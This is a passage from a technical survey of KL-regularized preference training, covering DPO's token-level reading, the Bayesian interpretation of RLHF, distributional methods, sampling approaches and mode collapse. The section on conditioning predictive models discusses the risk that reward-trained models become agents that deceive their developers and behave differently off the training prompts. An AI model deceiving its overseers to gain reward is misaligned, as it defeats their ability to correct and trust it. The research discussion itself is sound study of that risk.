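XPO adds one term to the DPO loss, α log π(ỹ), where ỹ is a response sampled from the reference model. Minimizing this term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model already gives. The action-value reading explains why this is a sensible way to explore. A response's reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus the value of the prompt. If the comparisons have already fixed that reward, a lower log probability implies a higher value for the prompt, which means that some other responses are better. XPO therefore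 favors the most optimistic policy among those that fit the data. In a preliminary experiment, it matched versions of DPO without the added term while using much less preference data.

### Tests of the token scores in 2026

Recent evidence gives little support to the idea that preference training assigns credit accurately. In their ProcessBench tests, Gao and colleagues scored each step by the running total (the action-value reading) or by that step's tokens alone (the advantage reading).

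| Scorer | Running total | Current step only |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Implicit process reward model | 23.8 | 25.4 |

Both scorers did better under the advantage reading, as one would expect if good early steps can hide a later mistake in the running total. But under either reading, both did worse than Gao and colleagues' own method, which trains the score at each point directly.

*Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in a DPO run overlapped only partly with those at the end. In a separate run that measured the credit weights Se-DPO learns, 33.6% of the top fifth of tokens early in training were also in the final top fifth, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Training could be correcting the scores, but a developer who used the early scores would reward different tokens than one who used the final scores.

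Some accounts go beyond this evidence. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) suggests that credit assignment may be a "free" byproduct of alignment training. It also describes the log ratio at each token as an action value, although *From r to Q* derives it as an advantage. This matters because the two can differ, as in the table for A, B and C, where the second token of B has an action value of 1 but an advantage of −0.52.

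### Earlier equivalents and the test of influence

The researchers who built these methods say explicitly where their ideas came from. Hejna and colleagues call the correspondence between advantages and policies their key insight. Yuan and colleagues present their result as a generalization of the one in *From r to Q*, and Xie and colleagues say their analysis builds on DPO's implicit approximation of Q\*. Mitchell and colleagues, who wrote before *From r to Q* appeared, relied on the original DPO paper's link between rewards and policies. They add that the Bayesian reading would justify their method equally well.

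The mathematics is older than any of these papers. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves optimal policies. Garg and colleagues used the mapping between rewards and action values in 2022 for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior. Watson and colleagues used the log ratio itself as a reward in 2023, and Hejna and Sadigh applied the mapping to preferences. *From r to Q* cites this work and says that the closest earlier methods still needed a reinforcement learning loop, which DPO does not need. The formulation therefore brought a known relation into language modeling, where every model already computes the necessary probabilities. Rafailov co-wrote the DPO paper, *Contrastive Preference Learning*, the emulated fine-tuning paper and *From r to Q*, so direct influence is likely and these papers are not independent cases.

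Implicit process rewards are the best example of a method that the formulation enabled. An explicit reward model can also score half a solution, but its training doesn't make that score an estimate of the final result. Cost isn't a competing explanation here, because the saving comes from the identity. Even so, developers could have obtained step scores in other ways. PPO's value network already predicts the eventual reward from a partial response and learns from scores for whole responses. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also lists methods that infer step labels from whether the final answer is correct.

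The case is weaker for emulated fine-tuning and XPO. Contrastive decoding had already subtracted a small model's log probabilities from a large one's, although it didn't treat the difference as a reward. Just before Xie and colleagues published XPO, two other groups published similar exploration bonuses without the action-value reading, treating each response as a single action. That reading did give XPO a guarantee for tasks with many steps.

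## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Reinforcement learning describes training in terms of rewards, advantages and action values, but the same training can be described as Bayesian inference. The reference model is then a prior belief about what text to produce, and the reward is evidence that updates it. This description has the same objective as RLHF, whereas DPO shares only the optimum.

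### The identity and its proof

The target distribution satisfies log π\*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. For any policy π, averaging over the policy's own responses gives

KL(π‖π\*) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β + log Z]

= KL(π‖π_ref) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z

= log Z − J(π)/β.

Rearranging the last line gives J(π) = β(log Z − KL(π‖π\*)).

The proof uses only the definition of π\* and needs Z to be finite, which is true whenever rewards have an upper limit. It assumes nothing about π, so π can be a half-trained network or one that could never represent π\*.

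### The dictionary

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability of each possibility before some evidence arrives. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence under each possibility, and rescales the result into a posterior. The formula for π\* has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues match the parts as follows.

| Reinforcement learning | Bayesian inference |
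|---|---|
| Reference model | Prior |
| exp(r/β) | Likelihood of the evidence |
| Optimal policy, π\* | Posterior |
| Z | Total probability of the evidence |
| J/β | Lower bound on log Z |
| Training the policy | Variational inference |

Variational inference is a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to use directly. Statisticians choose a family of manageable distributions and search it for the member with the smallest reverse KL divergence to the posterior. By the identity, the last stage of RLHF is such a search over the family of distributions that the network can represent.

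A likelihood can't exceed 1, so the dictionary works only if every reward is zero or less. Subtracting a constant from every reward achieves this without changing the target. In the running example, subtracting 2 gives A, B and C rewards of −2, −1 and 0, and at β = 1 the likelihoods are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret such likelihoods as the probability that a response is "optimal".

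Rejection sampling draws responses from the reference model and keeps each one with that probability. Here it would keep 38% of the draws, and the kept responses would be A, B and C in the proportions 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, which is the target distribution. This reaches the RLHF optimum without training a policy, but with a small β it may discard nearly every draw.

### Where the idea came from

Control theorists worked out the central idea well before large language models existed. Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 studied problems in which the penalty for acting is a KL divergence from how a system behaves when left alone, and found that this makes the equations linear. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed a method for inferring people's goals from their behavior, in which a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. Levine's 2018 tutorial presented such results as a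 single framework called control as inference, which assumes that an agent behaves optimally and then infers which actions it took.

Jaques and colleagues applied the KL penalty to sequence models in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 two years later. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) points out that Ziegler's paper states the optimal policy briefly, without a derivation or a reference. It supplies a proof and explains the connection to reverse KL.

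### The argument against reinforcement learning

Korbak, Perez and Buckley use the identity to argue in five steps that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about fine-tuning.

1. Maximizing reward alone collapses the model onto its highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect.
2. A KL penalty prevents this collapse.
3. Maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing a divergence from a target distribution.
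4. Minimizing a divergence also works in methods that don't maximize a reward.
5. Divergence minimization therefore explains why RLHF succeeds, and reward maximization does not.

They call this a double dissociation, neuropsychologists' term for evidence that two abilities are separate because a patient can lose either one and keep the other. They add that reinforcement learning gives no reason for the KL penalty, whereas the penalty is already part of the formula for approximating the Bayesian posterior.

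The claim about collapse is correct when a single response has the highest reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when many responses tie, maximizing reward permits collapse but doesn't require it. If an automatic check gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every other, a model that always repeats one correct answer has an average reward of 1. So does a model that produces all the correct answers in the same relative proportions as the reference model.

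Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse does harm even in translation and summarization, where one might think only the best output matters. Their reasons are that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

The KL penalty prevents collapse only when β is large enough, because the target distribution itself approaches a single response as β shrinks. The protection comes from giving the reference model suitable weight in the target. Minimizing a divergence is not enough, since a policy that always gives the same response minimizes the divergence from a target that assigns that response all the probability. The reinforcement learning formulation also includes the reference model, in its penalty.

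The identity is certain, but it gives no reason to prefer either interpretation. J is also the expected value of a modified reward, r(y) + β log(π_ref(y)/π(y)), so one can equally describe minimizing the divergence as maximizing this reward. Korbak and colleagues accept this and call it a redescription that doesn't motivate the modified reward. But the Bayesian derivation also starts from an unmotivated choice, the assumption that the evidence has the form exp(r/β).

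### What the evidence would be

In an ordinary Bayesian update, the likelihood is the probability of something observed, but nobody observes that a response is optimal. The developer also chooses β, which sets how strongly this supposed evidence counts. Halving β has the same effect as counting the evidence twice.

A real observation would lead to a different posterior. Suppose we know only that a person preferred some unseen response to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the likelihood is 0.27 if the response was A, 0.50 if it was another copy of B, and 0.73 if it was C. Bayes' rule then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.31, 0.35 and 0.34, far from the target's 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. RLHF uses real observations earlier, when developers fit the reward model to human comparisons.

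The correspondence with Bayesian inference is literal in one case, when the reward is the logarithm of a probability, such as a classifier's estimate that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and at β = 1 the target is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

### Divergence minimization without a reward

Korbak and colleagues cite generation with distributional control (GDC) as evidence that divergence minimization works without reward maximization. GDC, from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020), trains a policy to minimize the forward KL divergence from a chosen target.

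GDC's objective differs from reward maximization, even though each update looks like reinforcement learning. Training draws responses, gives each one a weight P(y)/π(y), and raises its probability in proportion to that weight. Here π is the policy, and P is the target distribution before it is divided by its normalizing constant Z. GDC can't be maximizing the average weight, because that average, taken over the policy's own responses, is Z for every policy that gives all responses some probability.

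The algorithm is less independent of reinforcement learning. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues improved GDC with a baseline, a standard reinforcement learning tool. They subtracted Z from each weight, which makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update. In one test, they trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to use the word "amazing". With batches of 256 samples, GDC with the baseline got the word into half of the outputs after about a million samples, while plain GDC never did. Researchers who had given up on reinforcement learning as a framework might not have looked to it for this improvement.

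The other half of the dissociation, that reinforcement learning degenerates without divergence minimization, has held up less well. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers that recommend dropping the KL penalty because it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Yu and colleagues introduced DAPO, and Liu and colleagues introduced Dr. GRPO. Both methods are variants of GRPO, and both were used to train working reasoning models.

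A defender of the Bayesian reading could reply that an objective without an explicit divergence term still contains nothing to prevent collapse. Training may have stopped before collapse happened, and an automatic check of mathematical answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward. This reply is a reasonable defense of the claim about the optimum, but it means accepting that a model can finish training in good condition without such a term, which contradicts the dissociation.

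The conclusion would not follow even if every premise held, because the two readings share one objective and no result obtained with it can be credited to one reading over the other. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their reading did not explain why the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, and that it gave little guidance on choosing settings such as the learning rate. The stronger case for the Bayesian reading is based on the methods it suggests.

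### Choosing the target separately

Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of the Bayesian reading is that it separates deciding what distribution the model should have from deciding how to approximate that distribution. A developer can then tell whether a bad result occurred because the target distribution doesn't capture what people want or because the model doesn't match it.

Khalifa and colleagues built GDC around this separation in 2020. They observed that most work on controlling text judged outputs one at a time, a view "encouraged by the standard RL goal" of maximizing a reward for each output. They wanted to set requirements for the outputs as a whole, such as that half of a model's biographies be about women.

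GDC begins with features φᵢ(y), which equal 1 if a text has some property and 0 otherwise, and a desired share for each. Of all the distributions that meet these requirements, its target is the one closest to the reference model:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y)) / Z.

To find the numbers λᵢ, the method samples texts from the reference model, reweights them by the exponential, and adjusts each λᵢ until the reweighted sample has the desired shares. It then trains a policy to match the target.

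With a single feature, Dymetman's analysis of binary rewards gives λ directly. If the reference model produces the feature in a share a of its texts and the desired share is μ, then

λ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − a)/a).

Khalifa and colleagues' biography model wrote about women 7.4% of the time. A target of 50% needs λ = 2.53.

This formula shows that RLHF's objective could have set the same target. With a reward of 1 for a biography of a woman, a reward of 0 for any other text, and β = 1/2.53 ≈ 0.40, the optimum is exactly 50% biographies of women. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues say that reward maximization can't define such requirements because a reward scores one text at a time. That is true without a KL penalty, but with one, scoring each text separately is enough, provided that someone works out the right value of β. A developer who thought of the reward as something to maximize would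 have had little reason to look for a β that puts the optimum at 50%.

The table gives Khalifa and colleagues' results for the biographies. They tested the requirement for women alone, and the four professions together.

| Subject of the biography | Before | Desired | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
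| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The policy fell well short on three of the five requirements. The researchers had fitted the target to meet the requirements closely, so most of the shortfall must come from the approximation. Separating the target from its approximation makes this kind of diagnosis possible.

They also ran 17 tasks that an ordinary reward can express, such as including a word or sounding positive. On these, GDC stayed closer to GPT-2 than PPO with Ziegler's KL penalty and produced more varied text, though PPO met the requirements slightly more often. In one task, the penalized PPO model wrote the same sentence in 4,418 of 10,000 samples, so the penalty did not always prevent repetition. Part of the comparison favors GDC because it measures the distance to GDC's own target.

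### Choosing the divergence

Once the target distribution is fixed, researchers can also choose which divergence to minimize. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak et al., 2023) notes that RLHF minimizes reverse KL while GDC minimizes forward KL, and examines whether the choice matters. It can affect the result when the policy is unable to match the target, and some divergences may also be easier to minimize.

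Their method, f-DPG, uses a single update rule for a wide family of divergences. Each response the policy generates gets a weight that depends on the ratio of its target probability to its current probability. The table compares the weights of three kinds of response with the weight of a response whose probability already matches its target.

| Divergence | 100 times too rare | 100 times too common | Impossible under the target |
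|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | +4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | +3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Under forward KL, a single rare response can dominate an update, which makes training noisy. Reverse KL is unusable for a strict requirement such as never swearing, because it gives an infinite penalty to any response the target forbids. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems.

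Go and colleagues compared these four divergences on 13 tasks, including reducing bias, keeping summaries factual and writing code that compiles. No divergence was best on every task, but Jensen–Shannon often gave a good balance between meeting the requirement and keeping outputs varied. Training on it often beat training on forward KL by a wide margin, sometimes even when they measured success by forward KL, so the loss that measures success is not always the best one to train on. The differences persisted as they scaled the models from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters, though even the largest is small by current standards.

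### Sampling from the target

Bayesian statisticians often sample from a posterior instead of fitting an approximation to it. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2024) applies this approach to language models. Rejection sampling wastes computation because it evaluates a response only when it is complete. Sequential Monte Carlo generates many responses in parallel, periodically discarding unpromising ones and copying promising ones.

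The method scores an unfinished response with a twist function. The ideal twist is exp(V\*/β), where V\* is the soft value of the unfinished response from the action-value reading.

In the earlier example, token u completes A, while token v leads to B 60% of the time and to C 40% of the time. At β = 1, the ideal twist is 1 after u and 4.59 after v.

1. Start 100 responses. About 50 begin with u and 50 with v.
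2. Resample in proportion to the twists. About 18 now begin with u and 82 with v.
3. Finish the responses that begin with v, which gives about 49 of B and 33 of C.
4. Weight each complete response by exp(r) divided by its earlier twist: 1 for A, 0.59 for B and 1.61 for C.

The weighted totals are about 18, 29 and 53, which match the target. Real twists are learned and imperfect, but the final weights correct for their errors on average, so a poor twist makes sampling less efficient without biasing the estimate of Z. Zhao and colleagues used the method to write reviews with a chosen sentiment, fill gaps in text, and find undesirable outputs that a model rarely produces. This last use helps safety testers.

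They also turned the identity into a way to check other methods. Since J/β equals log Z minus the reverse KL divergence to the target, a policy's own samples give a lower bound on log Z. Exact samples from the target, when available, give an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, so it limits how far the policy can be from the target in either direction. In the three-response example, using the reference model as the policy gives bounds of 0.70 and 1.35 around the true value of 1.03. A developer can use these bounds to check whether PPO has dropped responses that the target includes, which the reward curve would not reveal.

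### Reinforcement learning without access to the weights

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on models that developers can sample from but not train, because they have access only through a company's interface. The method uses the fixed model as the prior and targets the same policy that KL-regularized training would.

The method first collects trial runs and trains a small open model to predict how much more reward a run will earn. The agent then attempts each new task 15 times in parallel. At selected steps, the method copies attempts with high predicted rewards and drops those with low ones. The table compares the method's average scores with those from taking the best of 15 independent attempts.

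| Environment | Agent | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| Online shopping | GPT-5.1 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| Science experiments | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| Science experiments | GPT-5.1 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Crafting game | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| Crafting game | GPT-5.1 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

The method did worse in the last row. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 already played the crafting game well, which left little to gain and gave the predictor less varied data, so the predictor pruned some good attempts.

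On the science tasks, with the same three-billion-parameter model, Agentic Monte Carlo overtook GRPO at 25 attempts per task. GRPO uses most of its compute during training, while Agentic Monte Carlo has to sample again for every task.

These experiments follow the Bayesian derivation only loosely. The predictor estimates the ordinary expected reward instead of the soft value. The method also returns the highest-scoring attempt, whereas a sample from the posterior would sometimes score lower. Guided search outscores unguided search in most cases, but the scores don't measure whether the results follow the target distribution.

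### RLHF as conditioning a predictor

The Bayesian reading also influenced how some researchers reason about safety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats an advanced language model as a predictor of text that the world might produce. A prompt conditions the model on some text having appeared. According to the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", RLHF also conditions the model, but on something less direct, such as "the text that follows is helpful". The paper considers this hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

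If RLHF produces a conditioned predictor, developers can look for a condition that makes the model predict something safe, such as the work of a careful human researcher. If it produces an agent that pursues reward, changing the condition doesn't ensure safety, because the agent may deceive its developers to get reward.

Hubinger and colleagues use the identity to support the hypothesis. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of training is the pretrained model updated on the reward, and β sets the strength of the update. Without a penalty, the update is infinitely strong, as though the evidence were certain, so they recommend some form of KL regularization. They also recommend asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, which makes the update correspond to a definite condition.

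The form of the reward matters considerably. Suppose a model produces images, 10% of which contain a cat. If the reward is 1 for a cat and 0 otherwise, with β = 0.5, the optimum has cats in 45% of images. Conditioning on the presence of a cat would put one in every image. A reward of log P(cat) with β = 1 also does this when the judge is certain about each image.

Hubinger and colleagues give several caveats:

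- **Ambiguous conditions.** A reward for images that people find beautiful could lead a model to predict a more beautiful world, the taste of one rater, or a person trying to please the rater. All of these could earn the same reward.
- **Incomplete training.** The mathematical result describes the limit of training with an explicit penalty. Many developers instead stop early or limit the size of each step. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difference may be small in practice, since an explicit penalty gained no additional true reward at a given KL divergence.
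- **Mode collapse.** Tuned models often settle on a few responses in a way that the ideal update would not produce, so they may depart from it in more dangerous ways too.
- **Repurposed machinery.** A model that predicts people must represent how they pursue goals. Training on reward could turn that machinery into the model's own way of choosing actions.

The last caveat applies to the identity itself, because J depends only on the probabilities of responses to the training prompts. A predictor and a deceptive agent could give the same probabilities on those prompts and behave differently elsewhere, and the identity would hold for both. Hubinger and colleagues say that if the result held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to ensure that the conditioning hypothesis is true. That claim is too strong, because matching the posterior's outputs doesn't determine how a network computes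 them. Their call for work on which rewards lead to which conditions is better justified, and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning doesn't readily suggest that question.

### Whether the reading produced methods or explained them

GDC is two years older than the 2022 argument and is one of its premises, so the argument can't have produced GDC. Khalifa and colleagues derived GDC from the principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes published in 1957. Korbak writes in his thesis acknowledgments that half of the thesis material dates from an internship with Elsahar, Kruszewski and Dymetman, two of whom had created GDC. So distributional methods influenced the Bayesian reading, rather than the reverse. But the wider habit of specifying a distribution first did help to produce GDC, since Khalifa and colleagues say that reward maximization had encouraged people to judge outputs one at a time.

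The case that the Bayesian formulation influenced research is stronger for f-DPG. Go and colleagues start from the contrast between RLHF's reverse KL and GDC's forward KL, and someone who sees RLHF only as a reward and a penalty has no divergence from a target to replace. Saving compute doesn't explain the work, since changing the divergence saves no appreciable amount. But Korbak, Kruszewski and Dymetman co-wrote the paper, so it shows what people who already favored the formulation drew from it, not that the formulation changed other people's minds.

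Another method in the thesis applies conditioning during pretraining. Korbak and others scored the training text for how well it met human preferences, then trained a model to imitate text given its score. Of the methods they tried for pretraining with feedback, this one gave the best alignment and the most robustness to attack. The thesis presents it as a simple way to condition on human preferences. It credits the initial idea to Perez but doesn't say whether the idea came from the Bayesian argument.

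Outside this circle, Hwang and colleagues credit the equivalence most clearly. They say they turned to this known result because they could not train the models they wanted to improve, and they drew their method from the Bayesian reading. They could have drawn a similar method from other work, because Fleet of Agents, an earlier search method, already pruned and copied parallel attempts without a Bayesian derivation. When Hwang and colleagues tested Fleet of Agents' way of judging attempts on the shopping task, resampling at the same step as in their own method, it scored 0.580, against 0.562 for the best of 15. Replacing its prompted judgments with their learned predictor raised the score to 0.625. Most of the gain on that task therefore came from the value function, a standard tool of reinforcement learning.

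## What the KL penalty does and does not prevent

Developers add a KL penalty mainly to keep the policy's responses varied and to stop it from exploiting errors in the reward. The formula for the target distribution shows how well the penalty would achieve these aims if training worked perfectly, but researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it about variety.

### Two meanings of collapse

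In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train two models against each other. A generator rewrites a correct step in a mathematical solution to introduce an error, and a process reward model is trained to detect the error. A generator that produced only one kind of error would be of little use, so the researchers add a KL penalty and a bonus for spreading probability widely. They prove that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal generator does too, and they conclude that the generator can't collapse.

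*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula and concludes that, with common settings, the best policy often concentrates on one kind of answer, even with unlimited compute and perfect optimization.

Both derivations are correct. Juneja and colleagues use "collapse" for a policy that gives some responses no probability, while GX-Chen and colleagues use it for a policy that fails to give all the high-reward responses a high probability. The target distribution can avoid the first kind of collapse and still show the second. In the running example with responses A, B and C, the target at β = 0.1 gives C a probability of 99.993%. A still has some probability, but a user would see it only about once in 190 million responses.

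The first test is also too easy to pass. Language models compute their probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so an ordinary network passes regardless of its training objective.

Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates as the penalty shrinks. They set the coefficients of the penalty and the bonus to 0.01 each, and the generator earns a reward of 1 for an error that fools the reward model and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose two errors are equally likely under the reference model, but one always fools the reward model and the other never does. At the optimum, the first error is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as the second.

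### What sets the balance between two answers

Z cancels from the ratio of two target probabilities, as it does in DPO:

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential in the ratio of their target probabilities is 1, so β does not affect that ratio. Suppose a math problem has two correct answers, which the reference model gives 30% and 2% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The target gives the two correct answers probabilities of 53% and 3.5% at β = 1, and 93.7% and 6.2% at β = 0.1. In both cases the first is 15 times as likely as the second, as it is under the reference model.

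GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because optimizing the objective never makes the rarer answer more likely relative to the common one. But the rarer answer is now three times as likely as before, and the policy keeps all of the reference model's variety among correct answers. That is enough if the developer wants to preserve the reference model's proportions, but not if the developer wants equal ones.

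Unequal rewards are more dangerous. If two responses have the same reference probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, at β = 0.01 the target makes the higher-reward one about 22,000 times as likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means people prefer that response only 52.5% of the time. The target therefore gives nearly all of the pair's probability to a response that people barely prefer, and a reward model error of 0.1 would have the same effect. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the same gap produces a ratio of about 10⁴³.

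When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, one value of β makes the two responses equally likely. In one of GX-Chen's simulations, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while a rarer answer has a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The balance point is the difference in reward divided by the difference in log probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As this formula predicts, the optimized policy favored the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the rarer answer would be about 10¹⁰ times as likely as the common one.

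### Why the direction of the penalty matters less than it seems

Many researchers blame the loss of variety on reverse KL being mode-seeking and suggest forward KL instead. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this intuition to problems where the policy family is too limited to match its target. For example, when fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL spreads it across both. If the family is flexible enough to match both peaks, minimizing either divergence gives the same answer.

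The intuition also rests on confusing two uses of a divergence. Minimizing forward KL to a fixed target encourages a model to cover everything in that target, but using forward KL as a penalty against the reference model changes the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the reward with a forward KL penalty is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. They conclude that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

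The running example only partly supports this conclusion. At β = 0.01, both targets concentrate on C, which has a probability of 99.5% under the forward penalty and almost exactly 100% under the reverse one. But B still has a probability of 0.3% under the forward penalty, enough to show up in a few hundred samples, compared with less than 10⁻⁴³ under the reverse penalty.

### Making good answers equally likely

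GX-Chen's remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the target treats all good responses alike. The developer chooses a threshold for a good response. In each batch, MARA picks as its anchor, z, the good response that is most likely under the reference model. It then replaces the reward of every good response y with

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The bonus exactly offsets the lower reference probability. For the two correct answers above, at β = 0.1, the rarer one receives an extra 0.1 × log 15, or 0.27, and each has a probability of 50% under the target.

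The researchers first asked a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often, without losing accuracy. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended chat prompts and tested it on creative questions.

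| Training | Reward from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The researchers added MARA to RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The standard errors for the number of distinct kinds of answer are about 0.25, so only the forward version has a noticeable lead. No method kept the semantic diversity of the untrained model. In two drug discovery tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than a strong baseline, but their overall structure was no more varied.

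MARA's target gives the same probability to every response above the threshold, including strange ones that happen to contain the right answer. This is a drawback for long texts, where the strange responses may far outnumber the sensible ones. In practice the policy rarely samples the strange ones, but only because training stops before the policy fully matches the target, so developers who count on this are depending on incomplete training.

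### Right-or-wrong rewards

The case of equal rewards matters because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. Dymetman shows that, with such rewards, the target approaches the filtered model as β falls. The filtered model is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions, so a small β doesn't make the target collapse. Of all the distributions that always answer correctly, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence to the reference model.

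It can still make the policy collapse. If π and π′ are two policies, μ and μ′ are the shares of their answers that are correct, and K and K′ are their KL divergences from the reference model, then

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β(K′ − K).

As β shrinks, a small advantage in correctness outweighs any difference in divergence. This does no harm if the policy family contains the filtered model, which has the smallest divergence of any policy that is always correct. But a language model may be unable to represent the filtered model, and it can easily learn to repeat one correct answer instead.

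Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it chooses the third without access to the first. The reference model has no such restriction and produces correct sequences 35% of the time.

| β | Probability of 000 | Entropy of the policy |
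|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 0.04 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives roughly half its probability to the six correct sequences whose middle digit differs from the other two. The trained policy avoids these because it can't produce them reliably. At β = 0.2 it mostly writes 000, 111 and 222, which only require repeating the previous digit.

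Dymetman points out that other policies in the same family are much closer to the filtered model, but the closest one by forward KL is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model. A developer with such a limited family has to give up either variety or correctness.

If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the target is right 90% of the time at β = 0.23 and 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1. Lowering β below 0.1 hardly improves the target, but it increases the pressure on a limited policy to concentrate.

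### Training toward the filtered model

The filtered model assigns zero probability to wrong answers, which rules out training toward it with reverse KL. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher, Dymetman and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL as α approaches 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1.

Their method, α-DPG, samples answers from the current policy and gives each a score of

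(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

where p is the filtered model. Training then raises the probability of answers with above-average scores. At α = 0 these are f-DPG's forward KL weights, which give a correct answer that is 100 times too rare a score of 99. The same answer scores 9 at α = 0.5 and about 0.005 at α = 0.999, while a wrong answer always scores −1. Near α = 1, the method therefore treats nearly all correct answers alike, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and at lower values it favors the neglected ones. The researchers cap the scores at 10 because very large ones make training unstable.

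They tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A difficult theorem may need an unusual proof, so variety is useful. They trained a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others.

| Training | Success rate of a single attempt | Problems solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
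| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |

GRPO made single attempts more reliable, but given enough attempts, the trained model solved 11 fewer problems than the original. α-DPG with α = 0.25 solved four more than the original and had the best coverage of any method, while α = 0.9 did about as well as GRPO with the bonus. These gaps are small for a test of 200 problems, but developers can use α to trade reliability against coverage.

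Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the reverse KL divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes, but their own results complicate this explanation. The GRPO run that lost coverage had no KL penalty, so there was no finite divergence to minimize. In another run, a strong reverse KL penalty preserved coverage, as its defenders say it does, but lowered single-attempt success.

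### Is the objective or the training at fault?

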